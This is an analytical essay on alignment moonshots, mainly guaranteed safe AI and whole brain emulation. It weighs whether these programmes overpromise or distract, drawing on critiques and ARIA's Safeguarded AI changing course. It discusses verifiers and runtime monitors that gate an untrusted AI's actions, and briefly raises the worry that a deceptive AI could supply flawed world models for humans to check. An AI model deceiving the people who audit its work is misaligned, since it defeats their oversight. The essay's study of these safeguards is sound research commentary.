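# Are alignment moonshots comforting distractions?

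## What are alignment moonshots, and what are they accused of?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that case, because people can check a system's work only while they still understand it. A programmer can read a short program and correct it, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of data rather than from written rules. Many researchers worry that a system with subtly wrong goals could behave well under supervision and then do enormous damage once nobody can supervise it.

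Most people in the field do mainstream alignment work, which some of them call prosaic alignment. They train, test and study current AI models to make them safer step by step. They reward the models for answers that people approve of, try to provoke bad behaviour before release, and look inside the networks for the computations behind an answer (interpretability). Each step is useful by itself. A better test, for instance, catches more faults this year even if the field's larger hopes fail.

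An alignment moonshot is a research programme that is unlikely to succeed but would remove most of the risk from advanced AI if it did. Nearly all of the benefit would come at the end. The name is slightly loaded because the chance of success is an estimate, and the people who run such programmes often estimate it higher than their critics do.

Provable safety is one example. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes the goal as making harm as impossible as breaking a law of physics. In his proposal, a person writes a specification, a powerful AI builds a tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification, and a very small program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. A related family of proposals, guaranteed safe AI, would let an AI act only if a checkable argument bounds the harm it can do.

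Whole brain emulation means running a detailed computer model that reproduces how a particular brain works. The dialogue *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023) presents it as a third option, alongside slowing AI down and making alignment researchers more productive. The idea is to copy the researchers into computers and run them faster. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed the plan it discusses. He is also the first author of the main paper on guaranteed safe AI.

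The search for a mathematical theory of agents is older. In 2015 Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published an agenda for working out how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, hold beliefs about facts it cannot compute, and trust the successors it builds. They hoped that designers who understood such reasoning exactly could build a system whose goals remain stable as its abilities grow.

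### The charge in four parts

Critics suspect programmes like these of being comforting distractions. The phrase runs together four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The visions promise more safety than they can deliver.
2. They take people and money from more useful work.
3. They let governments and companies postpone regulation or a pause, meaning a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing more capable AI, whether voluntary or required by law.
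4. People choose them because they are comforting or interesting.

Overpromising can produce false reassurance, which is more confidence that a problem is being solved than the work can justify. This happens when the work falls short of its advocates' claims and somebody believes those claims. Provable safety has drawn the most direct criticism. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to symbols and rules rather than to physical things, and that no engineered system today has the kind of proof of good real-world behaviour that Tegmark and his co-author Steve Omohundro want. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing tool and likes formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification), complains in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* of papers that "substantially over-claim".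 Emulation may arrive too late. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* puts the first human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts at any task, probably within five to ten years.

Success would refute the claim, and so would evidence that the advocates promised less than their critics suppose. Dickson objected in an essay that proving an arbitrary strand of DNA harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years. A commenter replied that the proposals describe synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which is a far narrower thing to prove. Omohundro, in a reply to Dickson, likewise described the aim as infrastructure that a specified class of attackers provably cannot break. He also expected AI to reach the level of a mathematics PhD at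 proving theorems by 2026, and it has. That answers some of the scepticism about producing proofs, but less of the worry about what the proofs are about. If the aim is secure infrastructure, the title of his paper with Tegmark was badly chosen, because it calls provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI".

The claim about people and money depends on what those people would otherwise do. A moonshot takes a mathematician away from other AI safety work only if she would otherwise have done some, such as testing language models, rather than stayed in algebraic geometry. The other work must also be more useful, which is a separate dispute. Each loss matters more when few people work on the problem, and *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* warns that far fewer do than an outsider would guess. Hatfield-Dodds makes a mild version of the claim. He would rather people spent their time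 on threat modelling (asking directly what could go wrong and why) than on proofs that rest on a model of the world, though he still wants some of the field to work on verification. According to the emulation memo, investment before AGI arrives is probably not cost-effective.

Others make the criticism much more forcefully, but against other targets. Gabriel Alfour, in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), accuses the field of having spent a decade inventing alternatives to telling lawmakers plainly about the risk of extinction. Alfour originated a campaign by the advocacy group ControlAI to tell them plainly. The alternatives Alfour lists are model evaluations, interpretability and tactful think tanks, none of which is a moonshot. Stephen Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), thinks the community gives technical alignment more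 attention than that work's usefulness warrants, and wants the community to put government capacity, transparency and disaster preparedness first.

Evidence that the two kinds of work help each other would count against all of them. One of Alfour's critics looked up five of the British MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement and found only one speech on superintelligence among them, which drew heavily on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, made the general point in reply to Casper by comparing the situation to virus laboratories. One group can invent high-containment equipment while a second campaigns for laboratories to use it and a third campaigns against the dangerous experiments. This argument applies better to money and staff in general than to any one person, who can only be in one of the three groups.

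Delay is the gravest of the four claims and the hardest to establish. It requires showing that someone with the power to regulate or stop AI development was willing to act but held back because a technical fix seemed to be on its way. Casper made a version of the claim in a June 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He argued that companies say solving alignment will make their systems safe, which lets them justify moving fast without facing questions about their business models. He supports a pause, and would also press a button to halt research on automating alignment work and on scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). His complaint is about what AI companies do with their own models. It shows how the prospect of a fix could serve as an excuse, but not whether anyone has used a long shot that way.

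Advocates of at least one moonshot, however, have also called for regulation. In the talk that sets out provable safety, Tegmark proposes outlawing AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, much as the law forbids selling a drug whose side effects nobody has measured. He argues that the research supports such a law, because demanding bounds is reasonable if they are achievable. If they prove unachievable, his rule would amount to an indefinite pause. Supporters of emulation have a similar interest in regulation, since the 2026 memo finds most of its value in a scenario where a global moratorium on AI lasts long enough for emulation to mature. Even so, politicians might take hope from the research and ignore the proposed law.

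The claim about motives requires that researchers not only enjoy their work but choose it because it is comforting or interesting, and would choose differently if it were not. Casper observes that the field has always consisted mostly of highly technical people trained to solve well-posed problems, and that they find such problems to solve. Alfour thinks avoidance persists because it feels like professionalism and lets people see themselves as sophisticated. According to an essay in Reboot, it is doubtful that firms' approaches to alignment are suited to preventing catastrophe, because firms have products to sell. All three describe mainstream work or the field at large.

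Researchers who drop an agenda when it disappoints, or who advertise its weaknesses, are poor examples of people clinging to a comfort. MIRI, where work on the theory of agents was based, has left technical alignment for AI governance. In the uploading dialogue, Dalrymple gave about a 70 per cent chance that the need to read out proteins in nerve-cell membranes would stand in the way of his own plan. Such candour is weak evidence against the accusation, because a person can list a plan's obstacles and still take comfort in it. Even proof that researchers were seeking comfort would not change the merits of their agenda, since people sometimes work on the right problem for a silly reason.

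Nobody appears to have made all four claims together against moonshots. Casper comes nearest, arguing that alignment cannot deliver safety by itself, that it gets too much of the community's effort, that it suits companies that would rather not face checks on their power, and that it appeals to technically minded people. But his target is technical alignment in general. He mentions the 2015 agenda on agents only once, in a list of past programmes that bear little resemblance to today's problems. The full charge against moonshots therefore combines arguments made for other purposes, and evidence that a company uses its safety team to avoid scrutiny does not apply to a handful of people trying to scan a brain.

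One of the four claims can also be true while another is false. Emulation could be decades away, as the memo expects, even if no legislature has shelved a bill to wait for it. Technology that works can also serve as an excuse. Casper draws a comparison with nuclear engineering, where reactors and bombs both do what their users want, but the danger of war remains because its causes are institutional. A company could likewise have a safety method that works as described and cite it to resist oversight of everything the method doesn't cover. The claims are still connected, because if a programme had a good chance of succeeding in time, few people would object to the staff it uses, and a government that waited for it might even seem prudent.

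### Results and promises

Research results, such as a working proof checker or a wiring diagram of a fly's brain, change what people can do, while promises can change what people expect as soon as they are announced, decades before there is anything to use. Critics of moonshots mostly have promises in mind when they speak of reassurance and delay, but results can do harm without reassuring anyone. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would produce partial emulations before a complete one, and that AI developers could use what those reveal about how brains produce intelligence to build more capable machines. On that view, the research does damage at every stage short of full success, even if policymakers never hear of it.

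The distinction also matters for Casper's argument that lowering the risk of building a powerful system encourages companies to build more of them. He says this happens whether the reduction in risk is real or only perceived. If it is real, there is a gain in safety, but the extra risk-taking offsets part of that gain and may exceed it. If the improvement is only promised, companies take the extra risks without any gain in safety. Since a moonshot is only a promise for most of its development, this objection applies to it more strongly than to a modest technique already in use, provided that decision-makers pay attention to the moonshot at all.

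Defenders of moonshots have three main replies. The first is that ignoring long shots is itself a failure. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo suspects that charitable enthusiasm for bednets will come to look like a major distraction from malaria vaccines and gene drives. The second is that mainstream alignment work is the more dangerous comfort, because most researchers, according to *The Field of AI Alignment*, search where it is easy to look rather than where the answers are likely to be. The third is that each side shares the motives it attributes to the other. *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, for example, asks how keen interpretability researchers would be if they described their work as building tools for better AI products instead of as saving the world.

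## How much can a proof of safety guarantee?

Provable safety is the easiest moonshot to check against its promises, because its advocates have written down what they would prove and how. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that a proof covers every case, not just the ones somebody thought to test. No AI can prove a falsehood, however intelligent it becomes, so people could demand a proof with whatever an untrusted AI writes or proposes. Finding the proof might be very hard, but checking it is easy. The checker for one established proof system takes 300 lines of code.

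Their plan extends the same requirement to physical equipment. Chips would run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. DNA synthesis machines would reject any sequence without a proof of safety, and drones would not fly without one. In their example, a terrorist group wants an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it, and each step fails because the required proof is missing. The finished systems would mostly exclude neural networks, because their inner workings are too messy to verify. Neural networks would be used to discover useful methods, which other AI tools would extract and rewrite as ordinary code.

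Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI, and they base "only" on Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any statement that holds in every structure satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property with no proof must have some way to fail, which a powerful enough AI may find. This works for a program that the axioms describe completely. But a description of a drone or a laboratory always leaves something out, so the system can fail in ways the description omits even if the proof is correct. The theorem is a good reason to want proofs about software, but it doesn't show that a proof is enough when the software controls physical systems.

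### Three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a more careful design. An AI running an electricity grid, for example, would propose an action, and a separate verifier would check it against a world model and a safety specification before anything happened.

The world model is a mathematical description of what would follow from anything the AI might do, such as how the flow of power responds when it opens a switch or starts a generator. It has to cover every future effect that bears on safety, and where its builders are unsure, it should allow for too many outcomes rather than too few. The model gives odds for some uncertainties, like tomorrow's weather, and only the possibilities for those whose odds are unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behavior as the second kind. The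 model would include a range of things a grid engineer might do, without predicting which, and a plan would pass only if it were safe under all of them.

The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, such as the grid's frequency staying within a narrow band or the yearly chance of a blackout staying below a figure society has chosen. Designers of automatic controllers routinely write such specifications. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write, because whether advice does harm depends on who hears it and what they do next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Designers could substitute something measurable, but a capable AI may find actions that satisfy the measure and still do harm.

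The verifier works out whether the proposed action meets the specification if the world model is right. Its output may be a proof, an upper limit on the chance of failure, or an estimate that approaches the truth as the computer runs for longer. Dalrymple and colleagues grade all three components by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Component | Bottom of the scale | Part of the way up | Top of the scale |
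|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | No model, only assumptions buried in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (levels 0 to 7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts |
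| Verifier (levels 0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

For a strong guarantee, "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls for a verifier at level 8 or higher. At level 8, the people running the verifier know how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. At level 9, they get an upper limit on the chance of failure that is certain to be correct, but only relative to the world model. The verifier and the world model are rated on separate scales, so a level 10 proof could rest on a level 1 world model, a trained simulator that nobody can look inside. The grid's owners would learn very little from such a proof, even though it might be faultless.

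An invented example shows how much depends on the model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a catastrophe to one in a million if the world model is right. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, and that the chance of catastrophe is then 10 per cent. The total risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. A better proof, even one that reduced the first term to zero, would make no visible difference, whereas halving the chance of a wrong model would halve the risk. To bring the second term down to one in a million as well, the designers would have to be 99.999 per cent sure of their model.

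Dalrymple and colleagues do a similar calculation in a footnote. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that provably works for n steps should work in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of one in ten thousand, that minimum is about 90 per cent after a thousand steps and 37 per cent after ten thousand. They would count the model's unreliability as part of the guarantee, and might approve an AI's plans only for a short period before checking again. This is an honest way to state the guarantee if somebody knows ε, but it is hard to see how anyone would measure the chance that a model omits something its builders never thought of.

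### Does the proof reach the physical world?

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs concern symbols, and the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, illustrates the problem. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to make sure that the onboard software would not fail through bugs of its own. The tool did not cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would leave the other four-fifths.

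Omohundro replied with the example of bridges. The world has about five million of them, and collapses are rare even though engineers design them from greatly simplified equations and tables. An AI that designed a bridge could usefully attach a proof that the design follows the engineers' rules, and anybody could check the proof without trusting the AI. But another participant in the discussion objected that the rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand, and thought it would be easy to design one that obeyed every rule and still fell down. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, which is the case provable safety is meant to address.

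*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a better reply, which is that a model can be vague and still be true. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees may be right without predicting the temperature, and a proof that relies only on that limit will hold. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that could happen along with much that could not. It also needs less data. Dickson doubts that anyone could measure the starting state of a human body in enough detail to simulate it, and mentions a Google project that took years to map a millionth of one brain, but someone who wants only an upper limit may not need those measurements.

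The same essay applies the idea to viruses. According to the essay, showing that a virus cannot infect people does not require simulating a body. It is enough to check, in a tiny patch of membrane, whether any pairing of a protein the virus encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. Because this test is cautious, it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The task is far smaller than the one Dickson described, though still beyond present abilities, as the essay acknowledges. A proof about viral entry would also not cover harm from DNA that enters cells without a virus, which Dickson had pointed out is possible, for example if someone inserts it with gene-editing tools.

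A model can be vague and still be wrong. The essay's example of a good abstraction comes from Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose designers simulated the bat's squashy rubber with three extra springs. The model has worked so far, and the robot beats most people. But nobody has proved a limit on the error the springs introduce, and without that limit there is no guarantee.

For that reason, the advocates add a monitor that compares the world with the model while the system runs. If the two diverge, a simple and cautious backup controller takes over. In one version, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system back to safety a couple of steps from now, which is much easier to prove than safety for all time. In the invented example above, a monitor that caught nine out of ten model failures before they did damage would cut the total risk from one in a thousand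 to about one in ten thousand. The monitor and backup seem the most practical part of the scheme. They suit grids and aircraft, where trouble usually shows before it becomes irreversible. They would do much less for a released pathogen, because by the time anyone noticed the divergence there would be no safe state to return to.

Specifications run into trouble even where no biology is involved. A programmer who likes proof-carrying code commented under Dickson's essay that proving a program resists attack is difficult but feasible, since the proof concerns the program. To prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests, however, one would need a description of every system it might ever touch. Omohundro responded by falling back on the narrower aim of secure infrastructure. For example, a DNA synthesis machine would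 require a digital signature from a body that has approved the sequence. The proof would show that the machine obeys the signature rule, but the body's biologists would still have to judge whether the sequence is harmless.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine is the one described in the proof, with the same wiring and no hidden back door. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, cryptographic signatures can tie a proof to a particular system, and tamper-resistant hardware can protect the link. That is plausible for a chip, but it means somebody also has to model the hardware correctly.

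In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds draws the general conclusion that the design has only moved the problem, because someone must still convince him that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect them. They add that moving a problem can make it easier. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Whether this helps depends on the domain. The physics of a power grid is compact and well understood, like the rules of chess, but the effect of a political message on a million readers is not. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* more or less concedes this, recommending the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos and advising against it for chatbots.

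Hatfield-Dodds separately objects that even a small neural network contains a few billion numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He adds that if researchers simplify the mathematics by ignoring how computers round those numbers, their conclusions become irrelevant. This is an objection to proofs about a network's insides. It doesn't apply to the 2024 design, in which the verifier can check each output whatever produced it, or to Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal to replace networks with ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that replacement to cause no loss of performance. Hatfield-Dodds expects explicit software to do worse than machine learning at the things machine learning does best, so people would keep using the networks and somebody would still have to deal with their risks.

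Some theorists think the limits are deeper than engineering. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that even simplified versions of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This result concerns worst cases, and chip designers routinely run solvers on NP-complete problems. Omohundro's usual reply to such results is that engineers can choose designs that are easy to verify. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. Under their strict definitions, a safe system never makes a false claim and an AGI always matches or exceeds human ability. The result applies to a universal assistant certified as perfectly truthful, but not to a grid controller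 that may decline to answer.

### The cheap half and the expensive half

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro divided the production of proof-carrying code into four steps: discovering the method, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They considered the last two the hardest. They wanted people to write the specification, with help from AI. They had reason to expect progress on proofs, since the share of theorems in one standard library that AI could prove unaided rose from 56.5 per cent in 2020 to 82.6 per cent in 2022.

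*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark for automated theorem proving, rose from 26 to 63 per cent in one year. AI has since reached the PhD level that Omohundro forecast, so finding proofs no longer looks like the main obstacle.

But a mathematical conjecture is unusually well suited to proof. It is a few lines of symbols whose meaning experts settled long ago, and no fact about the physical world could make the proof wrong. An AI that proves one doesn't have to build a world model or agree on a specification. Dickson had granted that AI would help with proofs, but he saw the trouble in the earlier steps of modelling and specification, where he expected little help before superintelligence. That forecast looks shakier now that AI writes so much software, because a formal model is a kind of software. Advocates want AI assistants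 to draft world models, look for contradictions and invent cases that the drafts get wrong. But someone must still decide whether a draft matches reality, and if the AI might be deceptive, a person has to do it. Faster drafting could make matters worse by giving the reviewers more to read.

Cryptography shows how a correct proof can lose its value. To argue that a code is secure, cryptographers typically prove that breaking it would require solving some mathematical problem, and then assume that the problem is hard. Some widely used codes depend on the assumption that large numbers are hard to factor, which would not hold against a large enough quantum computer. A security proof based on that assumption would still be correct, but it would no longer protect anyone from an attacker with such a machine. Omohundro described this danger in his exchange with Dickson's readers, saying that people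 may add any belief to their axioms, but if the belief is false, every guarantee that used it fails. His own hardware scheme relies on cryptographic signatures.

### ARIA changes course

In 2024, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on guaranteed safe AI led by Dalrymple. The programme has since changed direction, but its original plan had three parts: mathematical tools for writing models and specifications, AI systems trained to use those tools, and demonstrations in fields such as energy and supply chains. ARIA hoped success would persuade the world that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

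In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the main phase of the second part. Dalrymple explained why in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each of the year's leading models had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that commercial developers would soon produce most of the abilities he had meant to pay for. He already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. When a colleague asked why they didn't just stop, he quickly agreed. The £18 million set aside for that work went to the mathematical tools.

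ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for demonstrations in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, with a formally verified firewall as Dalrymple's leading idea for a first proof of concept. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains the change with unusual bluntness. The original plan had supposed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which would have left room for a safer channel, but this hypothesis proved false. In spring 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents the handover as normal for an agency that appoints directors for about three years, and nothing in the record contradicts that.

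The revised thesis, published in May 2026, goes further than the interview did. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that, because AI is progressing quickly and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, the programme will aim to make society more resilient instead. She observes that trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions as machines take over the search for proofs, and she wants tools that help people audit them. She leaves open how far the programme can rely on AI models whose own alignment is uncertain, so the moonshot now depends partly on mainstream alignment work going reasonably well.

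The £18 million doesn't support the charge of overpromising, because ARIA moved it after AI became good at the task sooner than planned, which is roughly what the advocates of provable safety had predicted. The loss of the gatekeeper is more damaging. A gatekeeper that all powerful AI had to pass through might have removed most of the risk, while a verified firewall removes one kind of vulnerability. In November 2025 ARIA said that its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, but six months later the programme was no longer working towards the most ambitious part of that vision. But the programme's leaders announced these changes themselves, within about two years of starting, and said which of their assumptions had failed. People running a scheme mainly to reassure the public would have had good reason to keep quiet. The programme seems to have corrected itself by reducing its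 ambitions.

### Who overstates the guarantee?

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro called their path the only one. They described design software that makes only things that are provably safe for humans, and infrastructure that stops armies of persuasive bots from manipulating the media. No one has a world model for either. Their list of first projects is far more modest and includes computers that nobody can enter without valid credentials and better protection for power stations. Omohundro later said that he mainly wanted proofs for mundane things.

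Dalrymple and colleagues are harder to accuse of overclaiming. Their definition allows limits on probability as well as proofs of zero risk, they recommend a portfolio that includes ordinary testing, and they say that partial successes are worth having. Yet their examples include an AI that proposes ways to engineer the climate and verifiably stabilises it without harming ecosystems, which is hard to square with the later advice to stay with well-understood fields that chaos does not dominate. The word "guaranteed" also suggests more certainty than their definition requires. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is the most modest of the three. It does not promise "100% safety", and it limits the approach to AI systems that are dangerous enough to help someone cause large-scale harm but not clever enough to discover new physics by thought alone.

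Dickson overstated what the 2024 paper claims. He said that advocates in general believed they could guarantee failure rates of zero, but a reader pointed out that the paper describes limits on probability. His answer has some force. Against a determined adversary, he said, a DNA synthesis machine that makes a bioweapon 1 per cent of the time is hardly better than one with no guarantee, so for the threats that matter most the advocates need something close to certainty, even if they don't claim it. A proven limit of one in a million would satisfy most people, but as the invented example shows, that limit is only as reliable as the model used to prove it.

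There is less evidence about the wider audience. Neither Dickson nor Hatfield-Dodds names a minister, regulator or company that believed the inflated claims and relaxed. The critics seem to have taken the boldest claims most literally, and they were not reassured.

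## Can brain emulation help before advanced AI arrives?

Whole brain emulation would start from a person people already trust, whereas provable safety assumes that nobody can trust the AI. Fast copies of a careful researcher could work on alignment, as Dalrymple's plan intended, or do jobs that would otherwise go to an AI. In a more ambitious version, the copies would improve their own intelligence until they could protect everyone else from unsafe AI. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes writes that people worried about AI risk, Byrnes included, have traditionally regarded emulation before AGI as desirable but unrealistic.

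The trust depends on copying how the brain works as well as what the person does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none, because it would contain the same mechanisms that stored memories in the original brain.

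### Could a copied researcher learn?

In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, Dalrymple argues that a scan could ignore most of a brain cell's contents. People react within a fraction of a second, and in that time chemicals can diffuse only across a synapse, the tiny gap where one neuron signals to another. The rest of the signalling must be electrical, and voltage differences exist only across membranes. A scan would therefore need the membranes, the synapses and the proteins embedded in them. He called the plan the first concrete one he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, "given unlimited funding".

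A reader objected that this argument covers only three-second reactions, whereas research takes minutes or months of thought and may depend on slower changes in the synapses. Another participant proposed a thought experiment in which a mathematics Olympiad medallist is uploaded on the way into the exam, without the ability to form new memories. The copy might still do well. A sceptic replied that most of the medallist's figuring out happened in the months of practice beforehand. A frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know a great deal of string theory but be unable to write the next groundbreaking paper. AI models have since overtaken Olympiad medallists, so a copy that could only apply what it already knew would add little.

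Dalrymple conceded most of this in the comments. He wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. They might still be useful if people can split hard problems into pieces small enough for short bursts of thought, but he was unsure whether that is possible. He did not think uploading would save the world even if the learning problem were solved, which was partly why he had stopped pursuing it.

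### Scanning

To emulate a particular brain, researchers must scan it in enough detail to recover its wiring, and probably some of its chemistry. Separately, they must work out the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time.

Scanning destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, slice it and photograph the slices, and software traces each neuron from one image to the next. Electron microscopes show the neurons' shapes clearly but reveal little about which proteins are present. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve the synapses, and fluorescent labels can then mark particular proteins.

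*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how much of this work a human brain would take. Its author wrote it with the help of the AI model Claude, which drafted most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations, so the figures need checking. They cover a huge range, and the participants in the uploading dialogue had arrived at a higher one still:

| Method | Microscope-years for one human brain | Main limitation |
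|---|---|---|
| Light-sheet microscopes on expanded tissue (uploading dialogue) | About 6 million | 600,000 microscopes running for ten years, at a cost of $120 billion |
| Expansion microscopy at the speed already shown (2026 memo) | About 900,000 | Slow optics |
| Electron microscopy (2026 memo) | About 190,000 | Little information about proteins |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics (2026 memo) | About 16,000 | The fast optics do not yet resolve enough detail |

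The electron microscopy figure rests on a misreading. According to the memo, twenty microscopes "took" four years to scan a mouse brain, but Zanichelli and colleagues calculated that the scan would take that long if the microscopes never stopped. At the time of their report, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre, about a five-hundredth of the whole. The multiplication from mouse to human is correct, but the mouse figure is a projection.

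The lowest figure matters most because the memo uses it to estimate that a one-year scan would cost roughly $4 billion. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons extrapolates from mice at present prices and estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion. Schons led the 2025 report and is not hostile to the field. The $4 billion estimate depends on combining fast optics with a method of preparing tissue that has so far worked only on much slower microscopes.

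### Modelling

Researchers understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal over a few milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses strengthen or weaken over hours, and even less about how neurons grow and lose connections over weeks. High-resolution imaging kills the tissue, so nobody can use it to compare the same synapse before and after learning.

Brain emulation still has far to go, even for small animals. In 2024 a group modelled the fruit fly brain using its complete wiring diagram, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right. That is impressive for a model in which only the overall strength of the synapses could be adjusted. But the predictions mostly concerned feeding and grooming, and the model's neurons were inactive unless stimulated. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of a worm with about 300 neurons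 since 1986, yet the best recordings in the 2025 report captured only about half of those neurons at once.

The memo suggests growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and measuring what changes. A million measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many an emulation would need. Mistakes could be serious, because drugs and small genetic differences noticeably alter how people learn and feel. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after years of heavy medication, which would make its judgement about AI hard to trust.

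### The cost of running one

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a moderately detailed human emulation, without the ability to form new memories, would need a computer close in scale to xAI's Colossus, which they describe as having 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The memo's design includes the machinery for learning, yet its estimate is only 20,000 chips, within a range of 10,000 to 40,000. The design saves computation by updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it, and saves memory by storing numbers less precisely and deleting the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after that deletion. Schons also gives a figure of 20,000 processors, but for the simplest possible model of a neuron.

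So 20,000 chips is probably an underestimate. A higher number would strengthen the memo's argument, which is that emulations would be too expensive even with 20,000. Renting that many chips would cost about $40,000 an hour, and they could instead run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model.

The emulated researchers would not be very fast either. The computer has to update every neuron for each tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can begin the next. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 microseconds per step, but the neurons' equations alone would take about 11. The memo therefore puts the limit at around five times human speed. At that speed, an hour of an emulated expert's work would cost $8,000, compared with perhaps $200 for a living one. The largest attempt so far, which Schons describes, ran at 1/120th of normal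 speed. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University used 14,000 processors to simulate 86 billion simplified neurons, whose wiring they had partly guessed from an MRI scan.

### After AGI

AGI would probably speed up the research, but much of the work is physical. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and preparing a brain for scanning takes several weeks however good the planning is. Researchers would also want to emulate a mouse successfully before they destroyed a human brain. The memo's estimate is about six months if everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion, but its author thinks more than a year is more likely. Unless something stopped other people from improving AI during that year, AI would already outclass the emulations when they were ready. This is why the author sees most of their value in a world with a moratorium.

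The cost-effectiveness estimate follows from that. According to the memo, $100 million spent before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about nine days, because AI would soon redo most of the early work. Those days matter only if the moratorium would otherwise collapse just before the emulations were ready, to which the memo gives a chance of about 0.3 per cent. It puts the chance of a world that both has a moratorium and finds emulations useful at 1 per cent, and supposes that having them in time would then cut the risk of existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying these gives

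0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000003

or a reduction in risk of three in a million.

Every number in that calculation is a guess, and the result is sensitive to the 1 per cent. Someone who thought such a world ten times as likely would get thirty in a million, which would make the $100 million better value per dollar than the $10 million grant that the memo's author considers possibly worthwhile. The estimate is a reason not to spend billions on emulation now, but it does not settle whether a small programme is worth having, and it depends heavily on the prospects for a pause.

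### Could the research make things worse?

The critic who considers emulation research net harmful agrees that a finished emulation would be very valuable. But the critic objects to the partial emulations that would come first, such as accurate models of single neurons or small circuits, because AI developers could enlarge and train them for their own purposes. The critic expects most projects to stall at that stage.

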